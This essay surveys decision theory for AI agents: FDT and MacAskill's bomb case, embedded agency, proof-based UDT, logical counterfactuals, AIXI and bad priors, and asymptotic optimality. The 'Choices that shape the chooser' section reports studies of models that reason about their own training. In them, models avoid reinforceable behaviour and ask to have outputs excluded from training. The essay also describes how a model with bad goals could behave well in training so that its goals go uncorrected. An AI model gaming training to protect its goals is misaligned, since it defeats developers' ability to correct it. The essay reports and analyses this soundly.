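The best-known objection to FDT is in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who is now long dead ran a simulation of you and put the bomb there only because the simulation took the right-hand box. Her predictions were wrong about once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining all this, and you will never meet another agent or predictor again.

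CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb, because if your algorithm had the output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have gone left too, and there would be no bomb and nothing to pay. MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that if you are certain of your situation and of each option's outcome, you should choose the option that brings you the most utility. FDT violates this principle by recommending a box that you know contains a bomb.

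Defenders of FDT reply that people who would go left do better on average. Almost all of them find an empty box and save $100, and only one in a trillion trillion burns. That is a good bet unless dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. On this view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost despite enormous odds in their favor, and now calls it a mistake. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* traces such complaints to a failure to take seriously that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure.

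The comparison isn't quite right, though, because a gambler who loses has already placed the bet, while the person looking at the bomb has agreed to nothing and can still pay $100 to avoid it. Anyone who says she must accept the loss is assuming that a bet she *would* have made binds her, which is the point in dispute.

Another reply is that you can't be certain of your situation. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb and read the note, you might be the simulation, in which case going left would ensure that the real box is empty. This reply would make Guaranteed Payoffs irrelevant, since the principle applies only under certainty. But it works only if the simulation has experiences like yours and you care what happens to the real person. It would not apply if the predictor made the same prediction by studying your character instead.

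Guaranteed Payoffs has its own drawback, because it also requires the traveller who has reached the city to keep the $1,000. Anyone dying in the desert would want to stop following a theory that satisfied it. So if a theory satisfies the principle in every case, its followers will sometimes want to abandon it. Garfinkel tentatively accepts this consequence, while Yudkowsky and Soares allow violations of the principle.

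An absolute definition has to be stable, so anyone who wants one must agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the traveller. That doesn't require accepting every recommendation of FDT, but it does require accepting that some right acts make things worse for the agent at the time. A reader who finds this incredible has a good reason to doubt that stability should be a requirement. Those who accept that a correct theory may be self-effacing can still use CDT as a criterion.

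### Choices that shape the chooser

In all of these cases, somebody else responds to a prediction about the agent. A machine's choices can also change the machine itself. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a case they noticed while reviewing tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of scheming. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its outputs for further training. In deciding what to do, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and so become more likely later, or considered what kind of agent to be in future. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test materials didn't mention training or future models.

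OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during training. Sometimes the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes it considered the effect and went ahead anyway. It also generated requests for OpenAI to exclude some of its outputs from training.

This resembles choosing a policy, but it isn't evidence that the models follow UDT or FDT. Training on an action changes how the later model behaves, so a CDT agent that cared about its successors would reason the same way. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward.

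It does show why stability isn't always desirable in an AI agent. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted it to have. A model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well throughout training so that its goals weren't changed, and pursue them afterwards. Developers could correct such a model more easily if it were willing to change.

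## Can an agent reason about its own options when it is part of the world?

A language model that considers how its outputs will affect its own training is treating itself as part of the world it acts on. Most formal theories of choice don't account for this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game using a controller and a screen, and he never has to think about his own brain because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no clear boundary between herself and the rest of it. She is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes her, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. An agent in Emmy's position is called *embedded*.

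Alexei can easily make sense of the question "what would happen if I pressed the other button?" The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can give it any input he likes. But Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world. If she is a deterministic program, like the robot that was bound to take its umbrella, it is unclear what her other options are and what would have happened if she had taken one.

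### What makes something an option

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) defines an agent's options by how its actions depend on its beliefs and desires. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, whereas a hiker's beliefs and desires determine whether they turn left or right at a junction. A decision is available to an agent if some possible variation in its beliefs and desires would lead to it, and an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. This doesn't require the agent to be free from the laws of nature. A robot that took its umbrella had the option of leaving it at home, because it would have done so if it had expected a dry day.

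The options also have to be described properly. Suppose you find a bush whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Even if they are blueberries, and you can therefore eat a blueberry, your decision table should list "eat a berry from this bush" rather than "eat a blueberry". Under the second description, poisoning has a probability of about zero, so the berry looks safe. But descriptions must also be precise enough to distinguish everything the agent can do, and a marksman can aim a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways that he has no words for.

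Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. Each command that a robot can send to its motors gets its own label with no built-in meaning, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow each command. It might find that one command moves it left 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it in place, and it can revise those figures when the floor is wet.

This is a good answer for most machines, although somebody still has to decide which of a machine's internal states count as commands. Schwarz also sets aside some awkward cases, such as a demon who will strike the agent down if it is about to decide to turn left. The account provides no way to fill in the table's cells when the agent already knows which command it will send, or when someone else has predicted it.

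### How each theory runs into trouble

Evidential decision theory fills in the cells with conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). If Emmy is certain that she won't do A, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but Soares and Fallenstein, and also Demski and Garrabrant, use cases involving cosmic rays to argue that this slight uncertainty about its own actions isn't enough to solve an agent's problem. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path, which is worth 5, although the right-hand path is worth 10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent can expect to lose 20 through later mistakes. Under EDT, going right is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent goes left. This estimate is accurate because only damaged agents go right, but undamaged agents avoid the right-hand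 path only because of the estimate.

Another remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, which makes the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It will then learn that the right-hand path is fine. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might forgive it, so the agent could learn that stealing benefits it, even though nobody would hire it if it stole routinely.

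Causal decision theory avoids dividing by zero because an intervention sets the action to a chosen value, however unlikely that value was. But it needs a causal graph in which the action is a single node, and an accurate description of a computer has many transistors but no such node. We can usually draw a boundary around the agent and ignore its parts, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that the parts sometimes matter. An agent may overheat if it chooses an action that takes a lot of computation, or it may be spread over several machines.

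An updateless agent faces a harder version of this problem. It supposes that its *algorithm* has a different output, so its graph must include every place where that algorithm runs. The agent would have to recognise copies of itself that are written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to represent an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, and programs that tend to make the same choices as the agent even though nobody copied them from it. Nobody knows how to derive such a graph from a physical description of the world.

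### Choosing by proof

*Proof-based UDT* does without the graph. If the environment is itself a program with the agent somewhere inside it, we can ask what follows logically from the agent's having a particular output. Call the agent's output A() and the resulting outcome E(). The procedure uses *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state and prove facts about programs. It works like this:

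1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome o, take each action a in turn and check whether PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. Return the first action for which there is a proof.
4. If there is no proof for any action, go on to the next outcome. If the outcomes run out, return the first action in alphabetical order.

The actions can also be whole policies. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to an agent that runs the same procedure and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

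| Outcome sought | Action tried | Is there a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperate | No, because the copy cooperates too and the agent gets 2 |
| 3 | defect | No, because the copy defects too and the agent gets 1 |
| 2 | cooperate | Yes, so the procedure returns "cooperate" |

The procedure doesn't need a specification of where the agent is or which other programs are copies of it, because any proof has to account for both. But it needs a halting oracle to determine that no proof exists. It can also identify a good action only if PA can prove what the action leads to, which is a serious restriction in a world that contains chance or other agents searching for proofs about this one.

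### A program that always outputs Low

A worse problem is that in logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we ask the procedure for the best action available to a program that always outputs Low. PA can prove that this program doesn't output Med, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3", along with any other statement that begins the same way. If the procedure tries Med before High, it names Med as the best action.

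Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex something must be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. Schwarz's account sensibly implies that the rock has no options, because it has no beliefs or desires to vary. But the procedure could misjudge a sophisticated chess program in the same way as the rock, because PA can prove what any program that finishes will output by going through its steps.

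UDT doesn't make this mistake about itself. Suppose PA could prove that UDT will not choose some action a. PA would then also prove that if UDT chooses a, it gets the best outcome. UDT looks for a proof of the best outcome first, so it would choose either a or another action with such a proof. If it chose a, PA would have proved something false, which we assume it never does. If it chose the other action, it would get the best outcome, because what PA proved about that action is true. So either UDT gets the best outcome, or there are no misleading proofs of this kind for it to find.

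### Five dollars or ten

This protection depends on the order of the search. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's version spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". It takes $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and $10 otherwise.

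We would expect the agent to take $10, but given enough time it always takes $5. The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which says that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and take $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
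3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The proof is valid and P is true. The agent's only mistake is treating "if it takes $10 it gets $0" as a description of what would happen. Thinking longer won't help, because the agent has no false belief to correct. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and describes an agent that someone else can mislead by giving it a valid proof of this kind.

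Proof-based UDT takes the $10 because it first looks for ways to get $10. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) showed that, for simple agents that know the order in which they look for proofs, starting with the best possible outcome is the only order that guarantees the best action. This order has the same effect as an earlier rule, "playing chicken with the universe", under which an agent that finds a proof that it won't take some action immediately takes that action. Since PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof.

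The rule works, but Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If it would not, a definition that relied on the rule would be unstable.

### Writing down nine

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game in which UDT does badly without any misleading proof. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So the human writes 9, and the agent writes 1 and gets only $1.

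The agent's choice is hard to fault if the human will write 9 whatever the agent does, since any larger number would earn it nothing. Uncomfortably, though, the human gets nine times as much by being the worse predictor. An agent that insisted on 5 would do better against a human who had heard that it would. Whether it should insist depends on how much a different algorithm in the agent would have changed the human's reasoning, and proof-based UDT can represent that dependence only through implications.

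### What a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to do

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it doesn't give. Some are easy to understand. For example, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That would still seem true if somebody proved that some of these problems are hard, although in formal logic anything follows from a statement that has been disproved.

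A theory would have to explain why some of these suppositions are better than others. When we suppose that a program outputs $5 instead of $10, some law of logic has to fail, and Soares and Fallenstein want to know which law and what else changes with it. The outputs of exact copies should presumably change too, but arithmetic in general should not. The theory should also determine what happens to the output of a rough imitation of the program, and it should work with probabilities as well as proofs. Soares and Fallenstein admit it isn't clear that these questions have answers.

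Garrabrant once conjectured informally that, roughly, "if A, then B" is a real counterfactual if it has a short proof and "not A" doesn't. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that gets 5 for action 2. For action 1 it gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so earns 10. PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so it can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't prove that action 1 earns 10, and the agent takes action 2. PA can, however, prove that the agent would take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent, in which case action 1 earns 0. Since this proof is short and PA can't prove that the agent avoids action 1, the conjecture implies that action 1 would earn 0, when it would actually earn 10.

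### Agents that predict themselves

More recent work lets the agent predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Like Alexei, AIXI is outside its environment. Their variant, *joint AIXI*, assumes that the same rules generate its actions and its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the sequence of actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even that its reward always equals the action it has just taken. They don't know whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself. A standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

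*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that predict their own actions and choose by evidential reasoning. To avoid dividing by zero when considering an action they are certain not to take, these agents first give it a small probability, then let that probability shrink to zero. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is certain that it and its copy will both cooperate. To evaluate defecting, it starts with a model in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. In this model, if the agent defects, the copy defects too, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, defecting is still worth 1 and cooperating 2, so the agent cooperates.

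But other models approach the same certainty as ε shrinks. If we instead give the probability ε to the case where the agent defects and the copy cooperates, defecting is worth 3. The agent's final beliefs are identical in both versions, so they don't determine which version it should use. Meulemans and colleagues give an account of when behaviour is optimal by the facts, and not just by each agent's own beliefs. Their theory takes the missing counterfactual as an input, in the form of a "dependency distribution" that specifies how the agents' policies are related.

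They do offer a reason to expect similarity. A world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as a world with two different ones of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple worlds gives it more weight. When their agents play repeatedly, they eventually cooperate for good if they start with a strong enough belief that they are identical, and always defect if that belief is too weak. A non-relative definition would have to specify which prior is right.

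*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes a simpler suggestion. An agent that is still deciding may know that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, but it doesn't yet know which action that is. It therefore still considers it possible that it will take $5, and it can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what would follow.

This describes real deliberation well, since nobody can use the result of a calculation before finishing it. But the agent's choice then depends on its beliefs about computations it hasn't completed. Demski and colleagues note that logical induction, the best available framework for such beliefs, allows them to be almost arbitrary at the start, which makes them a poor basis for choosing a policy. A probability can also be defined without being sensible, as in the cosmic ray example. Demski and colleagues also sketch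 proofs that an updateless agent of this kind wouldn't want to rewrite itself. The most realistic proof assumes that the agent can judge the value of its future choice as well as if it knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is.

### Could we do without such a theory?

If an agent is a fixed program, there may be no facts about what would have happened if it had acted differently. We can still describe a decision problem with a gap where the agent goes, and imagine filling the gap with different programs. Benson-Tilsen observes that this gives the correct value for every action in a universe that responds only to the agent's action. But if the universe also contains a copy of the agent, this method doesn't tell us whether to replace the copy as well.

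A causal theorist holds the copy's action fixed when considering what would happen if the agent acted differently. On this view, we need only ordinary causal counterfactuals about the agent's physical action, and the remaining work is to draw the causal graph. The drawback is that the agent defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

People also make such choices without a theory. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might make the odd prediction that they would have to be blind to take the $5, and they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the puzzle remains even if counterfactuals are just something agents invent, because intelligent agents evidently do something that lets them choose well and we can't say what it is. They use the example to show that we don't understand even this very simple choice, not because they expect future machines to take the $5.

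If no satisfactory theory is found, Soares and Fallenstein suggest having a machine work out which decision theory people would want if they had more time to think. We would first have to trust the machine to do this well. In the meantime, an engineer can let a robot learn the effects of its commands and avoid cases where its own predictability matters.

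## Can one agent be best in every environment?

An agent that stands outside its world, like Alexei playing his video game, doesn't have Emmy's difficulties in working out what its options are. But it may know exactly what each option would lead to in every possible state of the world and still have no idea how likely those states are. Suppose it has to choose between three options whose utilities depend on which of two states is actual.

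| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Average at equal probabilities | Worst result | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 4 |

The *regret* of an option in a state is the gap between its utility and that of the best option in that state. C's regret is 12 − 8 = 4 in state 1 and 5 − 3 = 2 in state 2, so its maximum regret is 4. Three well-known rules give three different answers:

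- *Bayes* picks the option with the highest expected utility. With equal probabilities, this is A.
- *Maximin* picks the option with the largest min_s w(c, s), which is B.
- *Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest max_s [max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s)], which is C.

Here w(c, s) is the utility of option c in state s, and d ranges over all the options.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theorists agree on little more than discarding dominated options, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. None of A, B and C is dominated. They write that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only "reasonable" ways, and decision theory doesn't rank any of the three rules as more intelligent than the others.

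Each rule has a drawback. Maximin ranks options only by their worst case, so it would still choose B if A paid 12 million in state 1. Minimax regret can depend on options the agent doesn't take. If we add an option D that pays 0 in state 1 and 11 in state 2, C's maximum regret rises to 8 while B's stays at 7, so the rule switches from C to B. Bayes avoids both problems, but its choice depends on the probabilities assigned to the states. B is best if the probability of state 1 is below 0.4, A is best if it is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and C is best in between. A Bayesian definition of the ideal agent can be non-relative only if there is a prior that every such agent ought to have.

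### Why environments can't all count equally

No agent does best in every environment. If one did, we could avoid choosing a prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows this with a small example. In one environment, an agent whose first action is 1 gets a reward of 1 at every step forever ("heaven"), and an agent whose first action is 0 gets nothing forever ("hell"). In another environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in still has to choose a first action, and either choice leaves it with no reward forever in one of the two.

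Comparing agents by their average performance, with every environment counting equally, can also fail to identify a best one. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many possible outputs earns a reward, much as only one of, say, 1,000 combinations opens a safe. Whatever order an agent tries them in, it fails 999 times if the right combination is the last one it tries. If all combinations are equally likely, every order that avoids repeats takes 500.5 attempts on average, so none of these orders is better than another.

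The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997, show that all search methods that never repeat a guess do equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given finite size. A method that beats another on some problems must do worse on others. Some methods still work better than others in practice, because the problems people face are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems. The theorems imply that one agent can be better than the rest on average only if some environments count for more than others.

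### A prior that favours simple worlds

AIXI is Hutter's attempt to choose those weights on principle. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers roughly every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The value of a policy π in ν is its expected reward:

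V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

The discount weight γ_t determines how much a reward at step t counts, and the division keeps the value between 0 and 1.

The prior probability of ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on some *reference machine*, a simple computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the prior probability of one that takes 20.

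Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same weights to measure the intelligence of any policy:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all the environments. AIXI is the policy with the highest possible Υ. No computer can run AIXI, but if one could, AIXI would update its probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation and take the action with the highest expected future reward. The chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low Υ because it can only play chess. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

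The preference for simplicity is meant to capture how sensible people reason. Legg and Hutter point out that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which gives 10 as the next number, but also the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Nearly everyone says 10. They also accept that good reasoning sometimes leads to bad outcomes. In one of their examples, a questioner offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time, and you soon learn that you get the note by saying "yes", but you don't know that he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive, but we wouldn't call them more intelligent than you.

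Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This does not mean that AIXI earns the most in every environment.

That still looked like an absolute standard. Hutter called the theory "parameter-free", apart from the question of how far ahead the agent should look, and expected AIXI to be universally optimal. AIXI assumes almost nothing about the world, and nobody chose its prior to suit a particular task. The choice of reference machine is arbitrary, but an *invariance theorem* made it seem harmless. If a translator program of length q lets one machine run programs written for another, switching machines can add at most q bits to any environment's complexity. For pure prediction, this is nearly enough to show that the choice is harmless. When the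 same prior predicts a computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a badly chosen machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. It shows that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have little effect on utility. The extended agent still needs a universal prior.

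### How to ruin AIXI by changing the machine

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that there is no invariance theorem for AIXI. They constructed priors that give every computable environment some probability, as the definition requires, but make AIXI behave terribly.

The *indifference prior* makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The prior comes from a reference machine that reads the first m bits of any program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment described by the rest of the program. All masks of length m have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of m actions is equally likely to reach the environment. For m = 1, this pairs the environment in which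 action 1 leads to heaven with an equally likely one in which action 0 does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward. This brings back the no-free-lunch problem that favouring simple worlds was supposed to solve.

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy we like, such as always doing nothing. Call this policy the dogma. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior, and let ξ be the mixture of environments it describes.
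2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it disobeys.
3. Mix the two in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

If ε is 0.01, the agent starts about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Disobeying is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, even if it would lead to heaven under ξ. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from obeying, it will obey. As long as it obeys, its experience never changes its belief about hell, because ν and ξ predict the same observations. It will disobey only if the reward it expects from obeying falls to about 0.01 or less.

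This explains why a bad prior is so much worse for an agent than for a predictor. A weather forecaster who expects sun finds out about the rain anyway. An agent sees only the results of what it actually does, so a false belief about the alternatives can last forever. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and whose dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. It will average one third, while someone tossing a coin would average one half. (If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, since the threat of hell later on wouldn't deter it.)

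We can also make AIXI's intelligence score very low. Some computable policies score as close as we like to the minimum Υ, because a program can store the worst possible actions for the first k steps, and discounting makes the remaining steps nearly worthless. If we make such a policy the dogma, AIXI imitates it and scores close to the minimum by the original measure. We could also leave AIXI unchanged and change the measure instead. Suppose we put 99 per cent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable choice of machine, we can even make doing nothing almost the most intelligent policy.

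### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

If another policy does better than policy π in some environment, it does worse in at least one other. The two policies must act differently after some history h. A "buddy environment" first produces h, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the action π would take and 0 forever to any other agent. Policy π therefore does better in this environment. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to contain only one history and one action.

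The same argument applies to dominance, the one test that Dominitz and Manski say nearly all decision theorists accept. If every computable environment is a possible state of the world, no policy is dominated, so the test rules none out.

### Learning to act optimally in the end

A more modest standard would let an agent make mistakes while it learns, as long as it acts optimally in the end. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current position to shrink to zero. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only the average gap to do so, and therefore allows infinitely many bad mistakes if they become rare enough. Leike and Hutter's comparison of these and other standards, brought up to date, looks like this:

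| Standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best in the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it |
| Highest Υ | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimisation (the gap shrinks to zero after any history at all) | No policy achieves it in all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Impossible without randomness; possible with it if the agent's horizon is bounded |
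| Weak asymptotic optimality | AIXI fails it; agents that explore more can achieve it |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that the strong version is impossible for deterministic policies, using a pair of environments. In the first, the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row, because long runs lose too much reward. The second environment is identical until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards as in the first environment, at most ½ per step.

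Leike and Hutter's 2015 table lists the strong version as impossible without qualification, but the proof doesn't rule out an agent that acts partly at random. If such an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of exploring shrinks to zero, but it never stops exploring permanently. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built on this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to go on one if it expects to learn more from it. There is only a finite amount to learn under its prior, so it explores less and less, and its value approaches the best available in every computable environment. Their proof requires that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted over time. Lattimore and Hutter showed that even the weak version is impossible for some agents that do.

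AIXI falls short because it can stop exploring altogether. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives nothing at first, but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this will never happen. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that action 1 will never give a reward. Another try would now lose more reward than the agent could expect to gain, so it never tries again and won't find out if action 1 starts giving rewards at step 200.

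The agent's decision not to try again is hard to call irrational. It weighed what it could lose by trying against the chance of success, as a good Bayesian should. It still fails the standard of asymptotic optimality, because it didn't make a bet that looked bad on its evidence.

### What it costs to try everything

Agents that do meet the asymptotic standards have a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues proved that they must try everything, over and over again. However often something has failed, there is a computable environment in which one more attempt leads to heaven, and an agent that has to do well in every environment can't ignore it. If the agent keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, it will eventually take one. With a 1 per cent chance of destruction per attempt, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts. The only other possibility is that it loses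 the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean losing most of its abilities. (The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, but the known asymptotically optimal agents behave this way even if it does.)

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly, even if it also thought this very unlikely.

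Falling into hell isn't even a failure by this standard, which compares the agent with the best it could do *from where it is now*. An agent already in hell can't do any better, so it counts as acting optimally. Leike and Hutter, who raised both problems, doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good standard and left open what a better one would be.

An agent can explore more safely by letting a mentor do it. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee hands control to a mentor, perhaps a human, when it expects to learn enough from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar result: over the first T steps, the expected number of exploratory steps under a mentor grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, which is a shrinking share of the total. This is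 a sensible way to build an agent, but it doesn't provide an absolute standard of rationality, because how well Mentee must do depends on its mentor, and one of the guarantees in the 2026 paper depends on the prior probability the agent gives to the true environment.

### Is there a natural prior?

Someone who hopes that AIXI defines the ideal agent can object that the bad priors come from absurd machines. The machine behind the indifference prior has no programs shorter than m bits, and its design depends on the agent's lifetime. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

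Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he needed doesn't exist. We could instead require that a machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator, but the dogmatic machine might still qualify. With ε at 0.01, it needs a translator of at most 7 bits to run ordinary programs, and the translator in the other direction can be short too if the dogma is simple. We would also have to choose the standard machine.

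Dominitz and Manski reject the preference for simplicity because they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. But some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many environments and only finitely many below any given level of complexity, so any prior whose probabilities add up to 1 must assign very little probability to nearly all the complex ones. We can still assign probabilities to the first million environments however we like, though, and those may be the ones that matter.

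Genewein and colleagues suggest that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible may remedy this. The agent would in effect get its prior from our world, which may well make it more useful here, but someone has to decide which sources are interesting.

Adding exploration makes the prior matter less. Meulemans and colleagues mention *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. A dogmatic agent that did this would sometimes disobey, because it gives a 1 per cent chance to disobedience being safe. It would then learn that disobedience is safe, if that were true, but would end up in hell if it were not.

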